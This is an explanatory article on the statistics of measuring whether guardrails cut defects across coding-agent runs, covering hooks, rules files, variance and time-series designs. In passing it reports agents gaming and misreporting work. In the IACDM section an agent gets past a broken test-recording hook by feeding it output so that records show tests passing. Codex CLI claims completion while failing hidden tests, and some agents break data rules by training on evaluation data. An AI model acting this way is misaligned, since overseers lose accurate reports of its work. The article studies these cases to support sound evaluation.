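# Why it is hard to measure whether guardrails reduce defects across many coding-agent runs

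## What are guardrails for coding agents, and what does "fewer defects in aggregate" mean?

A coding agent is a program that takes a software task in ordinary language, such as "add a discount code to the checkout page", and edits a codebase to carry it out. Guardrails are the written rules, automatic reminders, and checks that refuse an action, each of which a team adds to prevent some kind of mistake. After adding a dozen of these, a team will want to know whether the agent now delivers fewer defects than it would have without them. This requires comparing many runs with the guardrails to many runs without them, and the difference to detect is often a percentage point or less.

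### What happens in a run

A coding agent consists of a large language model and a harness. The model produces text, which can be explanations, code or requests to use a tool. The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the system prompt, the tools and any guards, and it manages what the model sees. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to one widely used coding agent, describes the work as a loop. The model requests a tool call, such as reading a file or running a command, the harness carries it out, and the result becomes input to the model's next step. Asked to "fix the failing tests", the agent might run the test suite, read the error output, find and read the relevant source files, edit them, and run the tests again.

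A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. *Beyond the Agent Harness* (Hua, 2026) defines it as starting when someone dispatches the task and ending when the session reaches a final status, which may be success, failure, cancellation or unknown. A successful run produces a patch, a set of file changes that a person or a pipeline can merge. Models generate each word partly at random, and each word affects the ones after it, so two runs of the same agent on the same task can produce different patches.

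### The kinds of guard

A hypothetical team maintains the code of an online shop. Its guard set, meaning all the guards active in its system, consists of a rules file, a prompt before the first edit, a hook that blocks a command, and a check that the code compiles and passes its tests.

A rules file is a text document, usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md at the root of the repository, which the harness loads into the model's context when a session starts. The shop's file forbids changing a test's assertion to get past a failure. *AgentGuard* (2026), which derives guards from records of agents going wrong, states the same rule in five fields. They give the condition for applying the rule (the task requires a fix to the source code and the test exposes the bug), what the agent must not do (change the assertion), the exception (the task explicitly asks for a corrected test), what the agent should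 do instead (fix the implementation and rerun the test), and the stages of work at which the rule applies.

The team's prompt before the first edit reads "list everything that calls the function you are about to change". Anthropic's *Hooks guide* shows how a harness can insert such text. A hook is a user-defined command that the harness runs at a fixed point in the loop. The harness adds anything a hook prints at the start of a session to the model's context. One example in the guide inserts a reminder to use a particular package manager and to run the tests before committing.

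Hooks can also refuse. In another of the guide's examples, the harness hands each shell command to a short script before executing it. If the command contains the text "drop table", the script exits with code 2, the harness cancels the command, and the model receives a message that dropping tables is not allowed. (The script matches lower case only, so the same command in capitals, the usual way to write it, would go through. An enforcing guard enforces exactly what its author wrote.)

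The shop's compile and test check runs when the agent tries to finish. If the code does not compile or a test fails, the harness keeps the run open and returns the errors to the model. Developers can add their own rules to checks like this. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026) describes a rule that forbids files in an application's "clients" folder from importing from its "services" folder, with an error message that explains the intended layers. The agent broke rules like this a handful of times, then used the error message to correct itself.

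The rules file and the prompt are advisory guards, which only give the agent instructions. The hook and the compile check are enforcing guards, which run as code and can stop an action or send it back. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) reserves "real guardrail" for the enforcing kind, because a model follows a written rule most of the time but can fail to in a long session or an ambiguous situation. In *Harness-IF* (2026), agents across the panel broke rules in 23.8% of instances where the rule demanded an action and 20.8% where it forbade or capped something. Teams install both kinds for the same purpose, though, so "guard" here covers both.

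A guard can run as code without enforcing anything. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) checks every Python file for syntax errors and undefined names right after an edit and appends the findings to the tool result. The edit stands, and the model may ignore the findings. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, makes the same distinction in a set of guards in daily use. Only two of its six stages can block anything: a hook that inspects each shell command and a set of 17 checks before each commit. The other four are the rules file, task instructions that the agent loads on demand, a reminder after edits and a monthly audit of the documentation, and they all depend on a model or person acting on what they read.

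*Harness engineering for coding agent users* sorts the same mechanisms by timing, into guides that raise the chance of a correct first attempt and feedback sensors that let the agent correct itself before a person sees the work. The effect of guides is harder to measure, because logs record the mistakes that sensors catch but not the ones that guides prevent.

### Defects that arise, defects intercepted, defects that escape

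The agent introduces a defect when it writes faulty code. A guard, a test or the agent's own review may catch the defect before delivery. Otherwise it remains in the delivered patch.

*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) tested an enforcing guard, and its results show all three. The guard is a hook that targets one kind of mistake, declaring an outdated version of a third-party package. It compares every declared version with the package registry, blocks an outdated one and names the current release. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the model and the hook installed, the agent wrote an outdated version in 42 of 144 valid runs. In 39 of those, the hook's message led the agent to the current release, and in the other 3 the outdated version escaped. Hua's scheme for coding failures makes a similar separation, with one field for the earliest cause of the error and another for the control that should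 have stopped it, which reads "none" if something contained the error in time.

The defect rate is the share of runs whose delivered code contains at least one defect. A run in which the agent made six mistakes and fixed them all before delivery counts as clean, and a run that delivers three defects counts once. A run that delivers nothing also counts as clean, so a guardrail strict enough to make the agent give up would lower the defect rate but leave the work undone. A team therefore has to report finished tasks alongside the defect rate.

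### The aggregate effect

The aggregate effect of a guard set is a difference between two defect rates:

aggregate effect = (defect rate with guards on) − (defect rate with guards off)

Both rates must come from the same agent, with the same model and the same harness apart from the guards, on the same mix of tasks. Suppose the shop's team picks 500 past tasks and runs its agent once on each with the guards off, then once on each with the guards on. Every run delivers a patch, and 50 patches (10%) contain a defect with the guards off, compared with 45 (9%) with the guards on. The measured aggregate effect is −1 percentage point, where a negative number means fewer defects.

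The mix of tasks needs to stay the same because it affects how much a guardrail can lower the defect rate, as the experiment by Sharma and colleagues shows. Without the hook, the Opus agent declared an outdated version in 42 of 146 runs, or 29%. Of those 42, 30 came from tasks on GitHub Actions, a service for automating builds, where all 30 runs declared an outdated version. Without those tasks, the rate falls to 12 of 116, or about 10%. With the same agent and guard, the most that a perfect guard could lower the rate therefore drops from 29 percentage points to about 10.

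The hook cut the rate of this one mistake from 29% to 2% on tasks the researchers had built around popular packages. It would not have caught a logic error in the same patch. The experiment is therefore quite convincing evidence that the hook prevents this mistake, but it doesn't show whether the hook reduces defects in aggregate.

The log usually shows whether a guard stopped a given mistake, which concerns one action in one run. The aggregate effect is the difference between what the agent delivered and what it would have delivered without the guards, over every run, including those in which no guard fired. For example, a command that a hook refuses might have caused a later test failure, and the agent would then have repaired the damage anyway. In that case the guard intercepted a defect without reducing the number of defects in the delivered work.

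Guardrails can also add defects, which a count of prevented mistakes would miss. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a 278-word rules file. Dhuri's checkers found no real bugs of the kinds they looked for, with or without the file, so the file had none of those bugs to prevent. But one agent, Codex CLI, applied the file's rule about idempotency keys (tokens that stop a repeated request from taking effect twice) where the task had not asked for it, and its pass rate on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Each combination of agent, task and file ran only once, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

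### Statistical terms for judging a difference

The shop's team has 50 defective patches against 45 and wants to know how seriously to take the gap.

Suppose it makes five full passes over the 500 tasks with guards off, changing nothing in between, and finds 50, 45, 55, 47 and 53 defective patches. The mean defect rate is 10%, and the *standard deviation*, which measures how far results spread around their mean, is 0.8 percentage points. One of these unguarded passes matches the guarded result.

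The *standard error* is the standard deviation that an estimate would show if someone repeated the whole experiment many times. For a defect rate of 10% in 500 independent runs, it is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 500), or 1.3 points. This is more than the 0.8 above because a repeat would also draw 500 new tasks, and some batches are harder than others. The standard error of the difference between two arms (the conditions being compared, here guards on and guards off) is about 1.9 points when each arm uses its own 500 tasks.

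A *95% confidence interval* is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. It is roughly the estimate plus or minus two standard errors. With separate tasks in each arm, the shop's interval would run from −4.6 to +2.6 points, which is compatible with guards that remove nearly half of all defects and with guards that add a quarter more. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports a real case in which one agent configuration led another by 0.054 in score after a single run per task. After three runs per task, the lead was 0.0035, with an interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074.

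The *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the guards had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The shop's p-value is 0.59. A small p-value would not have been conclusive either. Jarmak cites work by Reimers and Gurevych in which up to 26% of comparisons between two identical systems were "significant" because the comparisons used only one score per system.

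*Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists; researchers usually aim for 80%. With 500 separate tasks per arm, a true fall from 10% to 9% would reach significance in only about 8% of experiments. So if the shop's test finds no significant difference, the team has learned almost nothing about whether a one-point effect exists.

A *paired comparison* runs both arms on the same tasks and compares them task by task. The shop's team did this with 500 tasks, which divide as follows.

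| | Guards on: defect | Guards on: no defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Guards off: defect** | 30 | 20 |
| **Guards off: no defect** | 15 | 435 |

Only 35 tasks had different outcomes in the two runs, 20 in one direction and 15 in the other, and the whole effect is the difference between those counts. Tasks that are hard or easy in both arms cancel out. Pairing the results by task therefore reduces the standard error to 1.2 points and narrows the interval to between −3.3 and +1.3, with the same number of runs. Zero is still well inside that interval, though, and two runs with nothing changed would also have produced some different outcomes. Pairing is valid only if both arms start from the same state. Jarmak discarded one planned comparison because one arm altered the repository before the agent saw it.

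This team will find it hard to get an answer for three reasons. First, the effect is small, because a guard can remove only defects of its own kind that nothing else would have stopped, and those may be a small share of all the defects that escape. Second, the noise is large. Jarmak cites a measurement in which the score from a single pass on one public benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Third, the result depends on the system tested. On the same tasks for Maven, a build tool for Java, Sharma and colleagues saw outdated versions in 6 of 30 unguarded runs with Opus 5.5 and in 19 of 30 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In Dhuri's test, the rules file that lowered Codex CLI's score by a third changed the other three agents' scores by less than 2.5 points.

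## Why do counts of what the guards caught not give the answer?

Most teams have logs of what their guards caught, but not two sets of runs, with and without guards, to compare. The harness can log each time a hook refuses a command or a check sends code back, and after a few months the shop's team might find 400 entries. That does not mean 400 fewer defects, because the log doesn't record what the agent would have done next if nothing had stopped it.

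### What a failure ledger can show

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi kept an unusually complete record of agent failures in one private repository of documents and small scripts, used for job applications, language study and paperwork. The case study covers six weeks in September and October 2026, when three agent tools edited the repository daily. The ledger, compiled from commits, change logs, audit reports and a diary, lists 118 failures. He responded to 23 of them by adding or editing a prose rule, and to 38 by adding or changing executable code, such as a hook or a pre-commit check. For the other 57, he corrected the affected document without changing the harness. Stale documentation was the largest class, with 48 failures, and only six failures were destructive or risky actions. Most of the 118 failures are not defects in delivered code, so the ledger is at best loosely comparable to one a software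 team would keep.

The firing counts come from 74 session transcripts from one of the three tools and cover a shorter period than the ledger. In those sessions, the hook that inspects shell commands blocked 13 of 19 recursive deletions and all four attempts at a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared repository. These 17 blocks shouldn't be compared with the 118 failures, because the periods and tools differ. The study doesn't report what the 13 deletions would have removed. Developers use the same command to clear temporary folders, so some of the blocked deletions may have been harmless.

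The ledger tracks whether failures came back after a fix. It lists 39 that did, 8 that did not for at least seven days, and 71 whose outcome is unknown, mostly because the study ended too soon after the fix. For stale documentation, each new check removed the pattern it encoded, but a different kind of stale statement turned up within one to nine days.

Replays are more informative than a log because they compare what happens with and without a fix. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi took five past failures, restored the repository to its state just before each fix, and gave an agent running Claude Sonnet 5.5 the original task three times with the fix and three times without it. The agent finished four of the five tasks, and in three of those four the failure never occurred, even without the fix. One of those three failures was a command that had once wiped uncommitted notes. In all six replays of that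 task, the agent saved the uncommitted changes first, so the hook written to stop the command had nothing to block. Only the fourth failure returned, with the agent leaving outdated counts in the documentation in all three runs without the check and in neither of the two runs it completed with the check.

Three runs are a small sample, since a mistake that happens in half of all runs would be absent from all three one time in eight. Even so, the replays suggest that some guards now target mistakes that a newer model no longer makes in that repository. Nobody could have learned this from the ledger alone. The 30 runs took ten minutes in total and cost about $3.55.

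The ledger also records harm done by the guards. The command hook matched raw text, so it blocked a documentation edit that only quoted a forbidden command, and the same false alarm happened again weeks later. A timer meant to keep agents from editing out-of-date copies ran while agents were working. It set aside and re-applied their local edits 197 times, sometimes leaving conflicts in the files. These problems are in the ledger because someone noticed them, but small mistakes that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi corrected in conversation are missing.

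A ledger like this is a good guide to which failures occur, which ones recur and where a guard misfires, but it can't be used to measure the guards' overall effect on defects. It lists failures rather than all runs, so it doesn't provide a defect rate. Apart from the replays, it also has no runs without the guards for comparison.

### Errors in the counts themselves

A guard log can be very inaccurate even as a count of events. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) audits the rules that one team used to evaluate a non-coding agent. One rule searched Chinese text for the word for "human", but 87% of its hits were the term for "AI", which begins with the same two characters. Another group of rules, for execution failures, was right every time it fired but found only a third of the failures. In Dhuri's test of a rules file, automatic checkers flagged 31 places in the agents' code. Dhuri reviewed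 them by hand, without knowing which arm of the test each came from, and found no real bugs.

Some events also go unrecorded. *IACDM* (2026) describes a hook that was supposed to record test outcomes but failed to register in 4 of 12 projects. Its stored state did not distinguish "the tests failed" from "no test result seen". In all four projects, the agent got past the block by manually feeding the hook real test output. The project records then listed the tests as passing and did not mention the broken hook, so an auditor who read only those records would have concluded that the hook had worked in all 12 projects.

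*Bounded Loops* (2026) reports 47 defects in the gates of a catalogue that had already passed review. Gates are the checks that decide whether an agent's work counts as finished. In 20 of the 47 cases, a gate accepted work that the testers had deliberately broken. The measuring program was also faulty. It could read only one kind of gate, so it dropped 24 loops that used other kinds without giving an error message, and the reported rate looked clean because it left out the hard cases.

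One fault can also produce many log lines. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform at Meta that tests changes to a recommendation system before release. Over 90 days, its isolated test servers contained more than 200,000 abnormal exits, many of them from the same process crashing and restarting in a loop. In another part of the platform, repeated bursts made up 39% of crashes but only 11% of failure episodes when the researchers counted each burst as one episode. A coding agent that retries a forbidden command five times inflates the count in a hook's log in the same way.

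### How a strong guard can have a small effect

Even if the shop's log had none of these faults, the number of firings would not by itself give the aggregate effect. The steps from that number to the effect are easiest to see with a hook that does nothing until it fires.

If the hook never fires in a run, that run goes as it would have gone without the hook. So the hook can change only the runs in which it fires. Of those, only the ones that would otherwise have delivered a defect can improve, because the others would have ended clean anyway. And not all of these do improve. The agent may find another way to make the same mistake, or the patch may contain a second defect that the hook doesn't cover. Against the gain stand any defects that the guard itself adds. This gives

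aggregate effect = a − (f × d × p)

where

- f is the share of runs in which the guard fires,
- d is the share of those runs that would have ended in a defect without the guard,
- p is the share of those would-be defective runs that the guard turns into clean ones,
- a is the share of all runs that would have been clean and that the guard makes defective.

As before, a negative effect means fewer defects.

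The shop's team now moves to a larger and harder set of tasks, on which 200 of 1,000 unguarded runs deliver a defect. Its new hook fires in 20 of the 1,000 runs. Of those 20, 10 would have ended in a defect, and the hook prevents 6. The hook stopped 60% of the defects in the runs where it fired, which is a good result for a guard, but the overall defect rate falls by only 0.6 percentage points, from 20.0% to 19.4%.

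Suppose the team also explains the hook in its rules file. The model reads that text in every run, including the 980 where the hook doesn't fire, and the text causes 3 new defects elsewhere. These defects halve the net gain to 0.3 points.

| | Runs per 1,000 | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| The hook fires | 20 | 2.0% |
| The run would have ended in a defect | 10 | 1.0% |
| The hook prevents the defect | 6 | 0.6% |
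| The added text causes a new defect | 3 | 0.3% |
| Net reduction in defective runs | 3 | 0.3% |

Counting every firing as a prevented defect would give 2.0 points, more than three times the true gain from the hook and almost seven times the net gain. Of the four quantities in the formula, the log supplies only f. The other three depend on how the same runs would have gone without the guard. Improving the hook would help less than one might expect, since even a perfect one that fired in the same 20 runs could remove no more than 1.0 point. (On tasks built to provoke a particular mistake, f and d can both be close to 1, which is one reason why experiments of that kind report large effects.)

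Companies that run experiments on websites have the same problem, since many users in an experiment never reach the feature under test. *Zero to Hero* (2021) gives the standard conversion: multiply the effect among users who reach the feature by the share of users who reach it. In the shop's case, the hook lowers the defect rate by 30 points (6 of 20) among the runs in which it fires. It fires in 2% of runs, so the effect across all runs is again 0.6 points. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) shows that users who never reach the feature dilute the effect and still add noise. Comparing only the runs in which a guard would fire is therefore one way to reduce the number of runs needed.

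That conversion assumes that the treatment has no effect on anyone who never reaches it. A silent hook meets the assumption, but a rules file doesn't, because it is in the model's context from the start of every run. Any harm it does is also spread over all runs, and no log line records it. Dhuri's rules file lowered Codex CLI's score by a third, but the agent's own reports gave little sign of trouble. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported the task complete with all tests passing. The tests it had written did pass in those steps, but it failed more than half of the hidden tests.

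Drills leave a narrower version of the same gap. Hua built a verifier that checks signed receipts for an agent's work and tested it on receipts that were forged, expired or issued for different code. The verifier rejected them all. Hua does not claim that fewer bad changes now get through, because there are no data on how often such receipts turn up in production. In the formula, a drill gives information about p but not about f or d. Incident records may not fill the gap either. For 10 of 18 past incidents in Hua's system, the records do not show which control should have caught the defect.

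### Why the gains of several guards do not add up

Adding up the estimated gains from each guard generally gives the wrong total, because guards overlap. Suppose the shop's team adds a test aimed at the same 10 would-be defects as the hook. On its own, the hook prevents 6 of them and the test would prevent 5. Adding these gives 11 prevented defects, when there were only 10 to prevent.

If the two guards miss defects independently of each other, the chance that a defect gets past both is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, so together they prevent 8. Epidemiologists use the same calculation for diseases with several risk factors. *Reducing low birth weight* combines the share of cases due to each factor as

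combined share = 1 − (1 − share₁) × (1 − share₂) × …

and *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* warns that a plain sum of such shares can exceed 100%. Independence is itself an assumption. If the hook and the test both miss the same awkward cases, the pair may prevent only 6 defects, and if they miss different ones it may prevent all 10.

Removing guards one at a time and adding up the losses gives a total that is too low rather than too high. Together, the hook and the test prevent 8 defects. Without the hook, the test still prevents 5, so removing the hook lets 3 more through. Removing only the test lets 2 more through, for a total of 5. The log doesn't show each guard's full effect either, because it records each defect only under the guard that stopped it first. The hook acts on a command and the test runs at the end, so a defect stopped by the hook isn't counted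 for the test, even if the test would have caught it.

Guards can also prevent more defective runs together than the sum of what each prevents alone. If a patch contains two unrelated mistakes, it takes both guards to make the run clean. To measure the effect of a whole guard set, a team therefore has to compare runs with the set on to runs with the set off.

### Comparing the weeks before and after

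The simplest comparison of that kind is to subtract the defect rate before the team added the guards from the rate afterwards. This is unreliable because teams tend to add guards after a week with unusually many defects.

Suppose the agent does 100 of the harder tasks each week and its true defect rate stays at 20%. The weekly number of defective runs will vary by chance around 20, with a standard deviation of 4, and the worst of ten weeks will typically have about 26. The team adds a guard after that week. Even if the guard does nothing, the expected number for the next week is 20, a fall of 6 points, and the actual number has a 91% chance of being below 26. The hook in the running example has a true effect of 0.6 points, a tenth of that fall.

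This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. It has long been a problem in evaluating health programmes for patients who are often in hospital. *Implementation Science Workshop* explains that the patients who use the most care in one year will probably use less in the next, so a programme that enrols them at their worst tends to look effective. One such programme in Camden enrolled adults with at least two hospital stays in the previous six months. A randomized trial of it by Finkelstein and colleagues, with 800 patients, found no significant effect on readmissions within 180 days, according to *Effectiveness of Social Needs Screening and Interventions in Clinical Settings*. The trial could separate the programme's effect from the natural fall because it had an equivalent comparison group, which a before-and-after comparison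 lacks.

Averaging over many months before and after adding the guards would reduce the effect of regression to the mean, but other things change over that time, including the model. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that the share of agents' changes that later led to bugs declined over time, and it gives better models and agents as a possible reason. A team that added guards during such a decline would see its defect rate fall even if the guards had no effect. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays, two older Claude models put a forbidden dash into 2 of 12 cover letters, while Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash put none into 12. These samples are too small to establish a difference between models, but a team that saw such a drop after upgrading its model could easily credit it to the check against dashes.

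The harness changes too, often without the team choosing to change it. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) studies successive releases of coding agents. One release of Qwen Code removed 817 lines of unused harness code, and token consumption fell by 13%. The mix of tasks can have a larger effect than either. Without guards, the shop's agent had a defect rate of 10% on the first set of tasks and 20% on the harder set.

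A change in reporting may be the hardest change to see. Of the 118 failures in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's ledger, 35 date from 14 October, when he ran two full audits of the documentation. A chart of failures per week spikes there because he looked harder. A team that starts to care about defects will often add guards and improve its bug reporting in the same month, and the better reporting can hide a real drop in defects.

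### A staged rollout at Meta

Nadgowda and colleagues made a more careful before-and-after comparison than most. Their platform replays recorded user requests against a proposed code change. Some of the changed code's calls reach services that real users depend on, so a faulty change can damage those services. The team introduced three guardrails against this, none specific to coding agents. One sends the calls to isolated copies of a service, another stops an experiment when a service it depends on becomes unhealthy, and the third confines the calls to a small group of servers.

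Because the guardrails were introduced gradually, the researchers divided the period into three. Of the experiments they measured, 46% ran before the rollout, 8% during it and 46% in an 81-day follow-up with all three guardrails active. Separating the middle period keeps partly protected runs out of the comparison. Their measure of the resources lost to the two kinds of failure that the guardrails target was zero in the follow-up. The equal shares before and after the rollout rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that there were fewer experiments that could go wrong.

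However, faults kept occurring in the follow-up. The guardrails limited the damage from faulty changes but did not stop people from writing them, and the researchers state that the result is "not a causal estimate" of a lower fault rate. The comparison had no concurrent group without guardrails, and the guardrails targeted kinds of failure that had already caused trouble, so the earlier period may have been worse than usual. The case for the guardrails rests more on how they work, since a request sent to an isolated copy cannot directly crash a server that handles real users. Most guards on coding agents lack a physical argument like this. A fall from some damage to none is also far easier to detect than a fall from 20.0% to 19.4%.

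### What an interrupted time series would add

A stronger use of the calendar is an *interrupted time series*, which compares the trend before a change with the trend after it. *The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies* describes the usual method, which fits a separate line to each period. For the shop's weekly defect rate the model would be

rate in week t = b₀ + b₁t + b₂D + b₃(t − T)D + error

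where T is the week in which the guards start and D is 0 before that week and 1 from then on. The trend that was already under way is b₁. The immediate jump when the guards start is b₂, and b₃ is any change in the slope afterwards. If better models were already lowering the rate by a tenth of a point each week, b₁ would absorb that decline and the guards would get no credit for it.

*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) applied the method to open-source projects that adopted AI coding tools. Activity in the main group of projects was already rising before adoption, and the model showed no reliable jump afterwards. Simply comparing averages could have made the tools look responsible for growth that started before they were adopted.

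The method suits a change made at a clearly defined time. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) add, in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, that researchers should decide in advance what form they expect the effect to take. Teams rarely add all their guards on one date. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's main rules file grew from 916 to 3,543 words in two weeks, and he added automatic checks on several later dates. A team that wants to use this design would have to hold its guards back and switch them on together. It should also pick the date in advance, since choosing a date because of a bad week reintroduces regression to the mean.

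A trend line cannot separate the effects of two changes made in the same week, such as new guards and a new model. To separate them, a team needs data from a comparison group that gets only one of the changes, such as a repository that receives the new model but keeps its old guards. *Impact of legislative reform on coercive measure use*, a study of psychiatric care, used comparison groups this way to account for shared trends and outside events.

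Comparing teams that choose to write guards with teams that don't requires the two groups to be otherwise alike, and they may not be. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) compared repositories by how developed their committed AI configuration was. After they adopted coding agents, code quality generally kept getting worse at the lowest level compared, while at the higher levels it worsened at first and then levelled off. The configuration may explain the difference, or careful teams may both write more configuration and review their code more closely. The study measured outcomes such as code complexity and warnings, which are only loosely related to defects.

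Even with a clean interrupted time series, the shop could not reliably detect the 0.6-point effect the team is looking for. With 100 runs a week for 26 weeks before the guards and 26 weeks after, and no noise except chance in the weekly counts, the standard error of the jump b₂ is about 2.2 points.

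## How much do identical runs of a coding agent differ?

The hypothetical shop ran its agent without guardrails five times on the same 500 tasks, changing nothing between runs, and the number of defective patches ranged from 45 to 55. Real agents vary by similar amounts. The largest set of measurements, which Jarmak also cites, is in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026).

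### Ten passes over the same tasks

The researchers used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from real open-source projects. The agent receives an issue and the repository, and automated tests check whether its patch resolves the issue. An unsolved task is not quite the same as a delivered defect, since a run that delivers nothing also fails the tests. But both are yes-or-no outcomes, so the arithmetic is the same. The researchers combined three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, then ran each of the twelve combinations through the full benchmark ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most probable token.

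Within a combination, the best of the ten passes beat the worst by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. For example, the model Qwen3-32B in the harness R2E-Gym solved 23.9% of the tasks on average, but single passes ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. The gap between best and worst grows with the number of passes, so the standard deviation is a better measure of the variation. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Bjarnason and colleagues cite work by Shen and others that found a median of 1.2 points on the same benchmark.

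With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two identical passes will differ by more than one point about 64% of the time. So a team that makes one pass with guards and one without will usually see a gap of more than a point, in either direction, even if the guards do nothing. Most published scores still come from a single pass, but some benchmarks now require more. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, requires at least five trials per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026).

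Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread between runs in any of the six pairings of three models with two harnesses. The standard deviations at temperature 0 were between 1.0 and 1.8 points, and the spread grew in four of the pairings. That growth may be chance, because a standard deviation estimated from ten passes is uncertain by about a quarter. Temperature 0 also lowered the score of DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training on coding, from 31.4% to 20.4% in nano-agent, a minimal harness that the researchers wrote. A team that tests its guards at temperature 0 but deploys the agent at another setting may be testing an agent that performs quite differently from the one it deploys.

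### How two identical runs come apart

Once two runs differ by one token, the model is working from different text in each, and the differences tend to grow.

In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the Paginator class of Django, a Python web framework. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run assumed a file path and searched only that file, while the second searched the whole directory. The first run had the right file but inserted the method in the wrong place, broke the file's syntax and failed the task. The second examined the code more carefully, found the right place and solved the task.

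We can't conclude from this pair alone that token 94 decided the outcome, because the runs could have diverged further at many later points. Early splits are normal. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference was at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0, so the lower temperature only delayed the split.

The splits at temperature 0 come from the inference servers, the machines that run the model. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes requests in batches, and the order of its additions can depend on the batch size. When two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in the totals can change which one the model picks.

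A rules file also changes the steps an agent takes during a run, so the outcome may change even on tasks where none of the rules apply. Pairing the results by task doesn't cancel out these changes.

### Fifty-two runs of one task

A full pass averages over hundreds of tasks, but a team that gives its agent one job at a time gets no such averaging. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured how much results can vary on a single job. They gave agents a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late and asked them to improve its predictions. The score was the AUC, the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. Guessing scores 0.5, perfect ranking scores 1, and the starting program scored 0.7148.

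Each of three agents made 52 runs with each of two models, for a total of 312 runs. Ten runs broke the task's rules on using data. Without those ten, the mean scores of the six agent-model pairings ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a gap of 0.0095. The typical standard deviation among runs of a single pairing was 0.0107, which is larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings. Comparing two agents on the same model by the average of three runs each put the weaker agent ahead in 28 to 44% of all possible draws.

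Scoring error explains very little of this. The test set held a million flights, so the standard error of a score is about 0.0005, and rerunning a delivered program changed its score by no more than about 0.0002 in the cases that were checked. The programs themselves differed in quality. Some agents also broke the rules, for example by training on the evaluation file. The seven highest scores all came from rule-breaking runs, and including all ten such runs raises the typical standard deviation to 0.0133.

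The study covers one task with a continuous score, so 0.0107 can't be converted into percentage points of defect rate. It does show that a small comparison can miss a real effect. Switching to a larger model raised the mean score by 0.0091, which was 7.1 standard errors from zero after about 150 runs of each model. When one run of each was compared, the smaller model still scored higher 28% of the time.

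### Memory limits, server load and silent updates

The machines an agent runs on also add variation. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a Terminal-Bench 2.0 experiment that changed only the computing resources and kept the model, harness and tasks fixed. At the strictest setting, the system stopped a task's container as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, and infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of attempts. Without resource limits, these errors fell to 0.5%, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher than at the strictest setting.

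Most of that gain came from approaches that the extra memory made possible, not from preventing crashes. Raising the limit to three times the recommendation cut the errors to 2.1%, but the score did not change significantly, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely cut errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4. The agent could now, for example, install a large collection of data-science packages. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten runs each.

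Guards use resources, so a limit that is the same in both arms can still bias the comparison. The shop's compile and test check runs whenever the agent tries to finish, so guarded runs could hit a memory or time limit more often. Since a killed run counts as clean, this would make the guards look better than they are. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes running each task five times and discarding the runs that failed for infrastructure reasons, such as a dead sandbox or exhausted credit. Discarding runs is safe in a test of guards only if the guards did not cause the failures, so a team should at least compare the number of discarded runs in each arm.

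Conditions also change over time. Anthropic reports, without a formal measurement, that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because traffic slows the connection to the model. Providers can also update a hosted model without changing its name. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka kept the agent versions and model names constant but could not control the software behind them. They checked the runs on the larger model for drift and found that the first and second halves had the same average to four decimal places. This is evidence against drift over a collection period of a day or two, but not over a test that lasts months.

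Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) warns that automatic harness updates can alter an agent's system prompt without visible notice. It also reports that, given the same prompt, one model wrote its application in Python on Linux and in .NET, Microsoft's own platform, on Windows. In another test, the user name "azureuser" appeared in every file path, so the evaluators could not tell whether the agent naturally preferred Microsoft's Azure cloud. The article gives few numbers, so these examples show what can happen but not how much it matters.

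Repeating runs reduces the noise from sampling and rounding but, as Jarmak points out, cannot remove drift caused by a provider's updates. If the shop's team ran its unguarded pass in March and its guarded pass in April, an update between them would affect only the guarded arm. Ten more passes in April would give a more precise estimate of the difference between the arms, but that difference would still include the update's effect.

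### Why a set of tasks varies less than coin flips

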